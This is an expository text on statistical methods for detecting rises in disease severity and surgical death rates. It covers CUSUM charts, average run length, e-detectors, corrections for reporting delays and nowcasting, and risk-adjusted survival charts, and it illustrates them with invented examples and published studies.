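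An analyst who trusts the model of the baseline can therefore calculate a lower threshold. The analyst can simulate many series with no change and count the false alarms, or use a Markov chain approximation, which divides the range of the CUSUM into small steps and calculates the chance of moving from each to the others. Salmon and colleagues found that the two methods gave similar answers in one application, but the simulation took about 300 times as long.

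The ARL is only an average. With a constant chance of a false alarm each week, an ARL of 104 weeks means a 39% chance of at least one in the first year. Song (2026), in *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data*, distinguishes an ARL guarantee from a limit on the chance of ever giving a false alarm. A rule with a long ARL may still be certain to give a false alarm eventually. Under the stricter limit, tests that start late in the system's life need much stronger evidence.

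### How much delay a longer ARL costs

A fair comparison between two rules requires similar ARLs. In the example, a single-week threshold of 21 has an ARL of about 630 weeks, slightly shorter than the CUSUM's 700.

| After the rise | Single-week threshold of 21 | CUSUM threshold of 4.64 |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm in the first week, risk doubled | 44% | 36% |
| Alarm by the end of the second week, risk doubled | 69% | 78% |
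| Alarm by the end of the third week, risk doubled | 83% | 94% |
| Mean weeks to the alarm, risk doubled | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Mean weeks to the alarm, risk up from 2% to 3% | 12 | 7 |

The single-week rule is better in the first week, as the theory predicts, and the CUSUM overtakes it in the second. The difference is small for a doubling, because one week of data is already strong evidence, but the CUSUM's advantage is much larger for smaller rises.

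Page designed the CUSUM to be practical and did not prove that it was the best rule. To judge whether it was, statisticians needed a measure of detection delay, which depends on when the rise begins and on the counts before it. Gary Lorden, a mathematician at the California Institute of Technology, proposed a worst-case measure in 1971. Much of his early work on detecting changes grew out of collaborations with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024, *Beyond boundaries*). Lorden's measure is the average delay after the rise begins, given the least favourable starting time and earlier data. For the CUSUM, the worst case is a rise that begins when the sum is at zero, so the mean delays in the table are also worst cases.

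Lorden proved that as the required ARL grows, no rule can have a worst-case delay meaningfully shorter than the CUSUM's. In 1986 George Moustakides showed that the CUSUM is exactly optimal by this measure for any required ARL. Both results assume independent observations and known distributions before and after the change. The worst-case measure is pessimistic. Moshe Pollak suggested averaging the delay over the earlier data instead, given that no false alarm has occurred. The CUSUM is optimal by that measure only in the limit of a very long ARL.

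For long ARLs, the delay of the best rule is approximately

ln(ARL) ÷ information per observation

The information per observation is the average score after the rise, which is 3.86 a week in the example. The logarithm appears because adding a fixed amount to the threshold on the log scale multiplies the ARL but adds only a fixed delay. The ARL multiplies because, when nothing has changed, the chance that a gambler turns £1 into £A is at most 1 in A. The extra delay is fixed because the CUSUM climbs by a steady average amount each week after a rise. Making the ARL ten times as long adds ln 10 ÷ 3.86, or 0.6 weeks, to the delay.

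The formula gives a mean delay of 1.2 weeks for an ARL of 104, but the true mean is 2.0 weeks. The formula underestimates the delay when the threshold is this small, partly because the service checks only once a week and the CUSUM usually overshoots the threshold. Shin and colleagues give an upper limit that holds for any threshold, which is 2.85 weeks here.

Delay depends far more on the information gained each week than on the ARL. If the service had 250 cases a week instead of 500, it would gain half as much information each week and the formula would give a delay of 2.4 weeks. If the risk rose from 2% to 3% and the score were designed for that rise, the information would be 1.08 a week and the delay 4.3 weeks.

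### When the assumptions are wrong

The calculations so far assume that the service knows its baseline exactly. Suppose instead that it estimated the baseline from ten weeks that averaged 10 serious outcomes, when the true mean was 12. Chance produces an average that low a few percent of the time. The average score when nothing has changed is then −1.68 instead of −3.07, and the ARL of the CUSUM falls from about 700 weeks to about a year. Overestimating the baseline makes false alarms rarer and detection slower.

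The true baseline may also change. Salmon and colleagues used a CUSUM to monitor the share of German salmonella patients in hospital. This share falls in summer and rises during the Christmas holidays, probably because people with mild illness do not need a sick note then and so do not see a doctor. It had also been rising for years as family doctors ordered fewer tests. They fitted a model of these patterns to data from 2004 to 2012, designed the CUSUM to detect a doubling of the odds of being in hospital, and kept the chance of a false alarm over 56 weeks below 10%. One of its two alarms came in January 2014, when the usual New Year peak was larger than the model predicted. They suspected that the holiday dates had made sick notes even less necessary, so more severe disease probably did not cause the alarm.

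Overdispersion can be an even bigger problem. If serious outcomes tend to cluster, the weekly count might still have a mean of 10 but a variance of 20. A count of 22 or more, enough to trigger the CUSUM from zero, would then occur in 1.5% of ordinary weeks instead of 0.07%, assuming a negative binomial distribution. That alone would limit the ARL to at most 68 weeks instead of the intended 104. Calculating the score from a distribution with the right amount of variation corrects this. For the salmonella patients, Salmon and colleagues used the beta-binomial, which lets the underlying risk vary from week to week.

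The size of the rise is also a guess. A score designed to detect a doubling averages zero at 14.4 serious outcomes a week, a severity rate of 2.9%. If the rate rises permanently from 2% to 2.8%, there are four extra serious outcomes a week, but the average score is still negative. The CUSUM will eventually signal after a run of high counts, but evidence does not build up steadily.

The generalised likelihood ratio method estimates the size of the rise from the data at each update. It takes much more computing, and Salmon and colleagues recommend a sensible fixed size instead, because the ordinary CUSUM performed reasonably well in simulations for rises of other sizes. That advice suits an agency that monitors thousands of series, but a service with one important series can reasonably look for several sizes at once, since the extra computing is for only that series.

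### E-detectors

Shin and colleagues generalise the betting argument so that the baseline need not be a single known distribution and the observations need not be independent or identically distributed. They define an e-detector as a non-negative statistic whose average value, at any time chosen using only past and present data, is at most the average number of observations up to that time. This must hold for every distribution that counts as "no change". The proof for the Shiryaev-Roberts statistic then applies unchanged, so a threshold of A gives an ARL of at least A.

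One illustration of the method uses the Cleveland Cavaliers' basketball results. The baseline included any pattern of results in which the team lost by an average of at least one point, and the only other assumption was that no game was decided by more than 80 points. With a threshold of 1,000 games, the method detected the team's improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned.

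In the invented example, the same approach allows the baseline to mean "a risk of at most 2%" instead of "exactly 2%". The risk can then differ between cases or change from week to week. As long as no case has a risk above 2% given everything that came before it, the weekly likelihood ratio still averages at most 1 and the guarantee of 104 weeks holds.

E-detectors also help when the size of the rise is unknown, because the average of several e-detectors is another e-detector. The service could run four Shiryaev-Roberts statistics, each designed for a different rise, and signal when their average reaches 104. At worst, the largest of the four has to reach 416 on its own. By the logarithmic formula, this adds ln 4 ÷ 3.86, or about 0.4 weeks, to the time taken to detect a doubling. Signalling when the largest reaches 104 would be faster, but would lose the guarantee.

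No e-detector can correct a baseline that is too low. If the risk sometimes reaches 2.5% in ordinary weeks, the service has to include such weeks in its definition of "no change". A score that compares 4% with 2.5% gains an average of 1.90 a week after the doubling, about half as much as with the lower baseline. The approximate delay for an ARL of 104 weeks then rises from 1.2 weeks to 2.4.

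## Building the reporting delay into the alarm rule

If outcomes were reported immediately, the CUSUM would usually detect the doubled risk in the second week. In the invented example, only 20% of a cohort's reports arrive in the week the cases began, and the rest take up to four more weeks. The service could wait until each cohort is complete, or count reports by the week they arrive. It could also estimate the missing reports and test the estimate, or compare the reports so far with the number expected by now.

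### Complete cohorts and report dates

The simplest choice is to wait until each cohort's reports are complete. The cohort of week 6, the first with the doubled risk, is complete at the end of week 10. The service can then use the CUSUM as before, with the same average run length (ARL), but every alarm comes four weeks later. At the doubled risk, 40 extra serious outcomes occur in those four weeks.

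Real reporting delays rarely have such a clear end. *Modelling reporting delays for outbreak detection in infectious disease data* (Noufaily, Ghebremichael-Weldeselassie and colleagues, 2015) models the hazard, which is the chance that a report arrives now if it has not arrived already, for laboratory reports of 12 infections in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. The delays had extremely long tails. According to *Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks From Laboratory Data With Reporting Delays* (Noufaily, Farrington and colleagues, 2016), the median delay was typically two to three weeks and most reports arrived within eight weeks, but the hazard then stayed roughly constant, so a few reports kept arriving. A system that waits for complete data therefore has to choose a cut-off.

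The national system for these laboratory reports avoided the wait by counting them in the week they arrived, which loses the information about which cohort each report came from. In the invented example, the expected weekly counts after the doubling are then 12, 15, 17.5 and 19. With the usual score, x ln 2 − 10, the first count gives −1.68, which leaves the CUSUM at zero. The next three give 0.40, 2.13 and 3.17, a total of 5.70, so the expected evidence passes the alarm threshold of 4.64 in the fourth week. A score designed for this gradual climb would accumulate slightly more evidence, 3.56 after three weeks and 6.76 after four, but would still cross the threshold in the fourth week.

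Counting reports by the date they arrive can also create artificial peaks, because laboratories send some reports in batches. In a year of norovirus data, the national system raised one alarm, at a peak in arrivals. Noufaily and colleagues found no such peak when they grouped the same data by specimen date.

### Right truncation and the nowcast

If the service groups reports by cohort, it has to allow for reports that haven't arrived yet. A recent case's outcome appears in the data only if its reporting delay is shorter than the time since the case began. This effect, called right truncation, lowers recent counts and makes reporting look faster than it is.

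The reporting triangle at the end of week 8 shows how large the second error can be. The service has received 48 reports from the cohorts of weeks 4 to 8, and 16 (33%) arrived in the same week as the case. The true share is 20%. If the service used 33% to scale up the 4 reports from week 8, it would estimate an eventual total of 12 instead of 20 and miss most of the rise.

Jerald Lawless published a correction in 1994 that compares each delay only with shorter ones, using only cohorts old enough to show both. For a three-week delay, those are the cohorts of weeks 4 and 5.

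| Delay | Reports with exactly this delay | Reports with this delay or less, same cohorts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 1 | 10 | 10% |
| 3 weeks | 3 | 18 | 16.7% |
| 2 weeks | 10 | 30 | 33.3% |
| 1 week | 18 | 30 | 60% |

The service then works backwards. If 10% of reports take four weeks, 90% arrive within three. Of those, 16.7% take exactly three weeks, which leaves 75% within two. The next two steps give 50% within one week and 20% in the same week, which is the true delay distribution, even though the risk doubled partway through the data. Dividing each cohort's reports by F, the share expected by now, gives the simplest nowcast:

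estimated total = reports so far ÷ F

A food poisoning outbreak in Germany in 2011 allowed a more demanding test. Sprouts contaminated with a toxin-producing strain of *E. coli* led to 855 cases of haemolytic uraemic syndrome (HUS), a complication that can damage the kidneys. In *Bayesian Nowcasting during the STEC O104:H4 Outbreak in Germany, 2011*, Höhle and an der Heiden estimated how many HUS patients had entered hospital each day. Reports took a median of five to six days to reach the Robert Koch Institute, the national public health institute.

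Their Bayesian nowcast treats both the delay distribution and the eventual total as uncertain. It repeatedly draws a plausible delay distribution and calculates the probability of each possible total given the reports so far, then averages these probabilities over the draws. A fuller version also assumes that the expected number of admissions changes smoothly from day to day, and allows for faster reporting after 23 May, when health offices began passing on suspected cases without the usual quality checks.

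After the outbreak, the researchers compared 330 nowcasts with the final numbers. For each of the 33 days from 2 June to 4 July, they scored the estimates for admissions 3 to 12 days earlier. They left out the most recent days because those estimates depended too much on chance. The score in the table penalises probability placed far from the true number, so a lower score is better.

| Method | Average score | True number outside the 95% interval |
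|---|---|---|
| Lawless | 15.23 | 16% |
| Bayesian, ignoring truncation | 1.79 | 7% |
| Bayesian, correcting for truncation | 1.77 | 5% |
| Bayesian, fuller version | 1.39 | 9% |

The Lawless method, which approximates uncertainty with a normal distribution, did badly with such small counts. If no reports had arrived for a day, it estimated zero admissions with complete certainty. Correcting for truncation hardly improved the Bayesian nowcast, because reporting had become faster and the uncorrected method happened to err toward shorter delays. With simulated data and a stable delay distribution, the correction helped at every lag. The fuller version was best on average, but not early in the outbreak, when it had few data and tended to extrapolate too far.

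Later models were also intended to support early warnings. *A modelling approach for correcting reporting delays in disease surveillance data* (2017) presents a fast Bayesian correction and applies it to dengue in Rio de Janeiro and severe respiratory infections in the Brazilian state of Paraná. *Multivariate Hierarchical Frameworks for Modelling Delayed Reporting in Count Data* (2019) also aims to forecast cases that have not yet occurred. But even an accurate nowcast needs a rule for how high the estimate must be to trigger an alarm, and Höhle and an der Heiden did not test one.

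### Why testing a nowcast causes false alarms

The nowcast varies much more than a complete count, so it should not be put into the CUSUM as if it were one. Before the rise, the newest cohort has an average of 2 reports, and the simple nowcast multiplies them by five. Each extra report that happens to arrive early therefore adds 5 to the estimate. The nowcast has the same mean as the complete count, 10, but its variance is 50 instead of 10.

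With complete data, it takes at least 22 serious outcomes in a single week to trigger a CUSUM that starts at zero, which happens in 0.07% of ordinary weeks. With the nowcast, five same-week reports are enough, because they give an estimate of 25 outcomes. Five or more arrive in 5.3% of ordinary weeks, so the newest cohort alone would cause a false alarm about once every 19 weeks, but the service wanted an ARL of at least 104 weeks.

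A Bayesian nowcast that starts from a strong expectation of 10 would vary less. But it would base most of its estimate of the missing reports on ordinary weeks, and so underestimate a real rise.

The same problem affects z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a count is above the baseline. EuroMOMO, a network that monitors deaths from all causes across Europe, corrects recent weeks for late registrations and publishes the excess as a z-score. Höhle and Mazick's *Aberration Detection in R Illustrated by Danish Mortality Monitoring* describes it as a project of 23 partners in 21 countries that aimed to detect excess deaths from influenza, heat waves and other threats, using one statistical model for all of Europe.

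A z-score for corrected data has to include the uncertainty of the correction. After the doubling in the invented example, the newest cohort is expected to have 4 reports, which gives a nowcast of 20, or 10 above the baseline. Dividing that difference by the standard deviation of a complete count, 3.2, gives a z-score of 3.2, which looks like strong evidence, but the correct divisor is the standard deviation of the nowcast, 7.1, which gives a z-score of only 1.4. If the alarm threshold were a z-score of 2, using the smaller standard deviation would cause a false alarm in 14% of ordinary weeks, compared with 2.7% for complete counts.

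Even complete data produce some false alarms. Höhle and Mazick applied the original Farrington method to weekly deaths of Danish infants, with a 0.5% chance of a false alarm each week, or a 28% chance of at least one over 65 weeks. It raised one alarm, in January 2008, and an investigation found no public health event that could explain it.

The service can reach the correct z-score more simply, without estimating the missing reports. It subtracts the 2 reports it would expect by now from the 4 it has, then divides the difference by the standard deviation of the partial count, √2, which again gives 1.4.

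### Comparing partial counts with partial expectations

This approach adjusts the alarm threshold for the delay, instead of adjusting the count. In the doctoral thesis *Advances in Count Time Series Monitoring for Public Health Surveillance*, Salmon (2016) gives two reasons for preferring it. First, all the uncertainty about the baseline and the delay is in the threshold. When a nowcast is compared with a predicted count, both numbers are uncertain, and their errors may be correlated. Second, epidemiologists can investigate the cases they have, without wondering about cases that are estimated but not yet reported.

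Noufaily and colleagues add up the reports so far from the current week and the previous m weeks, then subtract the number expected by now:

T = sum over i from t − m to t of [N(i) − μ(i) × F(t − i)]

Here N(i) is the number of reports so far from week i, and μ(i) is the baseline for that week's complete count. The baseline comes from the improved Farrington regression, and the delay distribution comes from roughly the past year of data. Before comparing the two totals, the researchers raise both to the power of 2/3, which makes the distribution of small counts more symmetrical.

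In the invented example with m = 2, the baseline total is 2 + 5 + 7.5 = 14.5 reports. For a 1% chance of a false alarm, the threshold is about 24.2 if the counts follow a Poisson distribution and the baseline and delays are known. After the doubling, the expected total is 16.5 in the first week, 21.5 in the second and 29 in the third, when it first exceeds the threshold.

Looking back over more weeks collects more reports, but just after a rise it also includes more cases from before the rise. Noufaily and colleagues calculated this effect for a doubling from 10 cases a week, the same rise as in the example. In their calculation, reports arrived slightly faster than in the example, with 15% arriving in the same week and 50%, 20%, 10% and 5% over the next four weeks.

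| Earlier weeks included (m) | Chance of detection by week m + 1 of the rise | Mean detection delay if detected by then (weeks) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 0 |
| 1 | 71% | 0.89 |
| 2 | 96% | 1.43 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 1.70 |
| 4 | 100% | 1.87 |

A delay of zero means an alarm in the first week. These figures are for a threshold that about one ordinary week in 40 would cross, which gives more false alarms than the CUSUM in the example.

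The researchers then simulated 310 weeks of past data and 12 weeks of monitoring, 1,000 times for each scenario, with a 1% chance of a false alarm each week. When cases rose from 10 to 19.5 a week, the method with m = 2 detected practically every outbreak within the 12 weeks. The mean detection delay was 0.65 weeks when most reports arrived within two weeks, and 1.56 weeks when they were slower. With slow reports, raising m to 4 increased the delay to 1.94 weeks, but the method then detected 68% of much smaller rises, from 10 to 13.2 cases a week, compared with 52% before. The best m therefore depends on both the reporting delay and the size of rise that matters.

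In separate simulations with stable delays and a target of 0.5%, the weekly false alarm rate was between 0.4% and 0.9%. The published variance formula includes the uncertainty of both the baseline and the delay distribution, so Salmon seems mistaken in objecting that the method ignores uncertainty in the estimates, which could make false alarms more common.

The methods are harder to compare on real data because nobody knows exactly which weeks contained outbreaks. Noufaily and colleagues ran the new method on 12 organisms over 52 weeks. As a benchmark, they applied the existing method to almost complete data, grouped by date of specimen. For *Campylobacter jejuni*, a common cause of food poisoning, the benchmark flagged 14 weeks, the new method flagged 6, slightly later, and the existing system, which used report dates, flagged none. Across all 12 organisms, the new method flagged 28 weeks,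 compared with 22 for the benchmark and 12 for the existing system. The researchers suggest that the new method may need a different threshold to keep the number of alarms manageable.

### Treating the triangle as an incomplete table

Salmon, Schumacher and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian outbreak detection in the presence of reporting delays*, fit one model to all the filled cells of the reporting triangle and treat the empty cells as missing data. They assume that a week's eventual total follows a negative binomial distribution with mean μ, and that each case has the same chance π(d) of being reported after d weeks. The number of reports so far is then also negative binomial, with mean μ × F, where F is the chance that a case has been reported by now.

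A regression estimates the baseline trend, the seasonal pattern and the delay distribution together. To set a threshold, the method draws plausible values of these quantities, uses each draw to simulate how many of a week's reports would have arrived so far, and finds the value that only 5% of the simulated counts exceed. The threshold for a given week therefore rises as more of its reports become due. With delays of up to 10 weeks, the method tests each week's count 11 times.

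Salmon used simulations to compare this method with the same method without delay correction, and with the improved Farrington method. The simulations covered 42 scenarios with different trends, seasonal patterns and amounts of variation, with ten series for each. The delays came from German salmonella reports in 2011, of which 3.5% arrived in the same week and 76% within two further weeks.

In series without outbreaks, every method's average false alarm rate stayed at or below the intended 5%. The median time from the start of an outbreak to the alarm was one week with delay correction and two weeks with the other methods. (The chart's caption gives these times in days, but its axis and the data are in weeks.) Delay correction lost its advantage over the improved Farrington method once three weeks of reports were in.

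The 5% applies to each test separately, so a week that the system tests 11 times has a higher chance of at least one false alarm. Salmon warns that repeated alarms about the same week could tire users.

The correction saved no time in the real outbreak the researchers examined, the German salmonella outbreak of 2011. By week 45, the institute knew of 34 of the 63 people who were eventually reported to have become ill in week 43. But the rise was so steep that every method, with or without correction, first signalled in week 44. The national salmonella laboratory had discovered the outbreak without any of these methods, after it noticed a cluster of samples from one clinic. Delay correction is more likely to save time when a rise is smaller, because early partial counts will then not exceed a threshold meant for complete counts.

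### A likelihood rule for cohorts

The Farrington group's total always covers the same number of weeks, and Salmon and colleagues test each week separately, so neither method accumulates evidence as the CUSUM does. But the likelihood ratio also works for partial counts, so the service can combine the cohort data with the CUSUM.

Suppose the risk doubled with the cohort of week v. Each cohort i from week v onwards has N_i reports so far, and F_i is the share expected by now. The mean of N_i is 20 × F_i if the risk has doubled and 10 × F_i if it has not. Dividing one Poisson probability by the other leaves

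likelihood ratio for cohort i = 2^(N_i) × e^(−10 F_i)

The evidence for a doubling that starts in week v is the product of these ratios for all cohorts from v to the present. Since v is unknown, the service calculates the product for every possible starting week and signals when the largest product reaches 104.

The table applies the rule to the expected reports at the end of week 8, when the risk has been 4% for three weeks. The score is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, N ln 2 − 10F.

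| Cases began in | Reports so far (N) | Share expected (F) | Score | Running CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 4 | 10 | 100% | −3.07 | 0 |
| Week 5 | 9 | 90% | −2.76 | 0 |
| Week 6 | 15 | 75% | +2.90 | 2.90 |
| Week 7 | 10 | 50% | +1.93 | 4.83 |
| Week 8 | 4 | 20% | +0.77 | 5.60 |

The largest product is for a rise starting in week 6, which is when the rise actually began. Its logarithm is 5.60, so the reports are about 270 times as probable if the risk doubled in week 6 as if nothing changed. The system signals because this ratio is above the threshold of 104, or 4.64 on the log scale.

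Finding the largest product is the same as running the CUSUM through the cohorts in order. The scores of recent cohorts change as more reports arrive, unlike scores in the ordinary CUSUM, so the service recalculates the latest five each week.

The ARL guarantee still holds because the bets remain fair. If nothing has changed, 2^(N_i) averages e^(10 F_i), so each likelihood ratio, and each product of them, has a mean of 1. Each week, a cohort's ratio is multiplied by 2^n × e^(−10π), where n is the number of new reports and π is the share that was due that week. This factor also has a mean of 1, whatever the earlier reports were.

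Each gambler now bets on every cohort from the week the gambler joins onward, and the stake also changes as late reports arrive. The argument for the Shiryaev-Roberts statistic is otherwise the same, so the ARL is at least 104 weeks. Betting on the same cohort every week does not weaken the guarantee, because each new bet is only on new reports.

If cohorts differ in size, the service replaces 10 in the formula with 2% of the cohort's cases, so that growth in cases alone does not count as evidence of greater severity.

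All this assumes that counts follow a Poisson distribution and that the service knows the baseline and the delay distribution. If serious outcomes cluster, or reports start to arrive faster than F implies, the ratios can average more than 1 before any rise, and the guarantee then fails.

Entering the nowcast N ÷ F into the ordinary score gives (N ÷ F) ln 2 − 10, which is the cohort score divided by F. Treating the nowcast as observed data therefore overstates the evidence from recent cohorts, by a factor of five for the newest and two for the one before it.

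### How soon the evidence crosses the threshold

The next table gives the expected evidence after each weekly update, starting from a CUSUM of zero. The first update is at the end of week 6, the first week of doubled risk.

| Update after the rise | No reporting delay | Cohort rule | Counts by report date | Complete cohorts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.86 | 0.77 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 7.73 | 2.70 | 0.40 | 0 |
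| Third | 11.59 | 5.60 | 2.53 | 0 |
| Fourth | 15.45 | 9.08 | 5.70 | 0 |
| Fifth | 19.31 | 12.94 | 9.56 | 3.86 |
| Sixth | 23.18 | 16.80 | 13.43 | 7.73 |

The expected evidence passes 4.64 at the second update with no reporting delay, at the third with the cohort rule, at the fourth with counts by report date, and at the sixth with complete cohorts. The cohort rule is therefore one week faster than counting by report date and three weeks faster than waiting for complete cohorts. Nowcasting has no separate column because a nowcast with the correct uncertainty uses the same partial counts as the cohort rule, and a nowcast without it does not have the guaranteed ARL.

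From the fourth update on, the cohort rule is always 6.37 units of evidence behind where it would be with no delay. This is the average reporting delay, 1.65 weeks, multiplied by the 3.86 units that a complete cohort provides. Using the same reports differently cannot recover that difference, because the missing reports have not arrived.

Actual counts vary, so expected evidence does not give the mean detection delay. At the third update, the service expects 29 reports from the three cohorts since the rise and needs 28 for their product to reach 104, but the chance of getting at least 28 is only about 60%. At the second update, it expects 14 and needs 17, and the chance of getting at least 17 is about 24%. The rules' true ARLs are all at least 104 weeks but differ, so comparing the rules' speed exactly would require simulations with thresholds adjusted to give the same ARL.

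## Using each case's follow-up time: alarms in hospitals and registers

The cohort rule needs only weekly totals and treats all the cases in a week alike. Hospitals and disease registers usually have a record for each patient, with the date of the operation or diagnosis, the patient's risk factors and the date of any death. An alarm that uses these records can adjust for differences in patients' risk. It can also count the time that recent patients have survived so far, before their final outcomes are known.

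### A score for each patient

A surgical unit's death rate can rise because its surgery has become less safe or because it has started accepting sicker patients. Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, separated these explanations by scoring each patient's outcome according to p, the patient's risk of death as estimated before the operation. Their risk-adjusted CUSUM adds up the scores patient by patient and, like the ordinary CUSUM, resets to zero whenever the total would fall below it.

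The usual version looks for a doubling of the odds of death, which are p ÷ (1 − p). Doubling the odds turns a risk of p into 2p ÷ (1 + p), so the log likelihood ratios are

score if the patient dies = ln[2 ÷ (1 + p)]

score if the patient survives = ln[1 ÷ (1 + p)]

Steiner and colleagues tried this on 6,994 heart operations at one British centre between 1992 and 1998. Within 30 days of surgery, 461 patients (6.6%) died. The researchers estimated p from the Parsonnet score, which combines age, diabetes, kidney function and other risk factors.

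| Patient | Risk of death within 30 days | Score for a death | Score for a survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk (Parsonnet score 0) | 2.5% | +0.67 | −0.024 |
| High risk (Parsonnet score 50) | 54% | +0.26 | −0.43 |

It takes about 28 low-risk survivals to offset one low-risk death, but a single high-risk survival more than offsets a high-risk death. With the alarm threshold at 4.5 and a starting value of zero, an alarm would take seven low-risk deaths in a row or 18 high-risk ones. The average number of patients before an alarm (the average run length, or ARL) was about 9,600, or roughly nine years of operations.

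Trainee surgeons at the centre had a death rate of 2.5%, and an unadjusted CUSUM made them look much better than their colleagues. But they operated on straightforward cases, and if serious difficulties arose, a consultant took over and the case counted as the consultant's. Risk adjustment can correct for the easier cases but not for the handovers, because p reflects only the patient's condition before surgery.

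The Parsonnet score also leaves out lung disease and the difficulty of operating on a patient's coronary arteries. Surgeons judge these subjectively and could exaggerate them to make their results look better than predicted. Steiner and colleagues therefore want an independent clinician to examine the deaths behind every alarm.

A widely used alternative plots expected deaths minus observed deaths and never restarts. A surgeon with a good record builds up credit on such a chart, which can delay an alarm when results get worse. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, simulated surgeons with an expected death rate of 10% and gave each six deaths in a row, from patient 94 to 99. At patient 100, the CUSUM was above its threshold for every surgeon, but the alternative was beyond its limit for only 32%.

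### Waiting for day 30

The risk-adjusted CUSUM scores each patient on whether they die within 30 days, so a survivor's score is not known until day 30. The heart centre performed about 1,000 operations a year. If the odds of death doubled overnight, its surgeons would operate on about 82 patients, with about five more deaths than usual, before the first of these patients completed 30 days of follow-up.

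Entering deaths immediately but survivors only after the waiting period would make the chart drift upwards whenever the number of operations grew, even if the risk had not changed. The chart would be comparing deaths from a larger recent group with survivals from a smaller earlier one.

The solution is to lower the score for each day a patient survives. Suppose a patient has a 2% risk of dying within 30 days, and half of this risk falls in the first ten days (both figures are invented). The chance of surviving ten days is then 99% if nothing has changed, and about 98% if the risk has doubled. A patient who is alive on day ten therefore already has a score of ln(0.98 ÷ 0.99), or about −0.01. One survivor is very weak evidence against a doubling, but 500 of them contribute −5, enough to cancel about seven deaths.

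### Deaths compared with accumulated hazard

Biswas and Kalbfleisch (2008), in *A risk‐adjusted CUSUM in continuous time based on the Cox model*, developed a chart of this kind to monitor organ transplant centres. It uses each patient's hazard, which here means the chance of dying now for someone who is still alive. The sum of these hazards over all patients and days, written Λ, is the number of deaths expected so far. If N is the number of deaths since day s and Λ is the hazard accumulated since then, the evidence that the hazard doubled on day s is

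N ln 2 − Λ

The chart shows the largest value over all possible starting days. Each death raises this value by 0.69, and it falls slowly between deaths. It falls faster when the hospital is treating sicker patients, because more deaths are expected.

The cohort score in the invented example, N ln 2 − 10F, has the same form, with 10F in place of Λ. But Biswas and Kalbfleisch's chart assumes that the hazard rises on one date for everyone still at risk, including earlier patients. That assumption suits a change in aftercare or an infection on a ward. In the invented example, the risk rises only for new cases, so the chart amounts to counting reports by the date they arrive and is a week slower than the cohort rule.

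The starting day with the largest value is also an estimate of when the rise began, so investigators can use it to choose which period to examine. Assareh and Mengersen (2012) tested such estimates for a related chart in *Change Point Estimation in Monitoring Survival Time*, using simulations based on the same heart centre. A Bayesian estimate of the date was more accurate than the CUSUM's own, and it improved with longer follow-up.

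### Estimating the size of the rise

Biswas and Kalbfleisch's chart needs an assumed size for the rise. The CGR-CUSUM, which Gomon, Putter and colleagues (2022), in *CGR-CUSUM*, introduced, uses the generalised likelihood ratio method to estimate the size instead. For each possible starting patient, it takes all the patients from that one onwards and divides their deaths by the number expected, N ÷ Λ. If this ratio is above 1, the evidence is

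N ln(N ÷ Λ) − (N − Λ)

The chart again shows the largest value. Because it groups patients by when they entered, it suits a rise that affects only new patients.

The next table applies both formulas to the invented example at the end of week 8, three weeks after the rise. Without a rise, the service would expect 14.5 reports by then from cases since week 6.

| New severity rate | Expected reports | Evidence, assuming a doubling | Evidence, estimating the size |
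|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 21.75 | 0.58 | 1.57 |
| 4% | 29 | 5.60 | 5.60 |
| 6% | 43.5 | 15.65 | 18.79 |

Estimating the size of a rise never gives less evidence of a rise than assuming the size, even when nothing has changed. The CGR-CUSUM, which estimates the size, therefore needs a higher threshold to avoid extra false alarms.

Gomon and colleagues simulated 3,000 large hospitals for each size of rise, with each chart's ARL set to about 15 years. The table shows the mean number of days to an alarm. The CGR-CUSUM figures are upper limits because they come from a simpler version that never signals earlier than the full chart.

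| True hazard compared with baseline | Chart assuming 1.4 times | Chart assuming 1.8 times | CGR-CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 409 | 639 | 480 |
| 1.4 times | 205 | 240 | 229 |
| 1.8 times | 127 | 119 | 117 |
| 2.4 times | 91 | 81 | 71 |
| 3 times | 75 | 65 | 52 |

A wrong assumption matters most when the true rise is small. The researchers prefer a fixed size if the rise is likely to be small or if they have good prior information. The absolute delays do not apply to most hospitals, because about half of the simulated patients had the bad outcome within a year.

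The CGR-CUSUM can be unstable when outcomes are rare. Suppose an implant fails the day after surgery, when the patient's accumulated hazard is only 0.0001. The chart can start with that patient, so it estimates that the hazard is 10,000 times the baseline and jumps to 8.2. In their study of real hospitals, Gomon and colleagues capped the estimate at six times the baseline, which would reduce this jump to 1.8.

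The limit matters most in small hospitals. In another simulation, the hazard doubled, and the researchers set the thresholds to give each chart about a 10% chance of a false alarm in six years. Without the limit, the CGR-CUSUM detected the increase in fewer small hospitals than the risk-adjusted CUSUM with its fixed follow-up period. With the limit, it did better than Biswas and Kalbfleisch's chart at every hospital size, even when that chart correctly assumed a doubled hazard.

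### Hip replacements and bowel surgery in the Netherlands

The Dutch Arthroplasty Register records joint replacements and how long the implants last. It compares hospitals with a yearly funnel plot, which shows each hospital's share of implants that failed within a year against its number of operations. The plot flags hospitals outside the range that chance would explain. Gomon and colleagues compared this method with three CUSUMs, using data on hip replacements at 97 hospitals from 2014 to 2020.

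Among hospitals that the funnel plot flagged in the first three years, Biswas and Kalbfleisch's chart signalled a median of 15 months earlier than the plot, and the CGR-CUSUM 17 months earlier. They were 7 and 9 months faster, respectively, than the risk-adjusted CUSUM, which could not use a patient's one-year outcome until it was known. These medians leave out hospitals that a chart did not detect. Both faster charts missed two hospitals that the funnel plot had flagged. Biswas and Kalbfleisch's chart flagged one hospital that the funnel plot had not, and the CGR-CUSUM flagged two.

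The faster charts were also set to raise fewer false alarms. Their thresholds allowed a 5% chance of a false alarm over six years, whereas the funnel plot had about the same chance over three years. But nobody knows which hospitals had a problem, so we cannot tell from the comparison which method was right when they disagreed. The baseline was also the average of all the hospitals. The charts could therefore find a hospital that was worse than the others, but a rise at every hospital would have been partly absorbed into the baseline.

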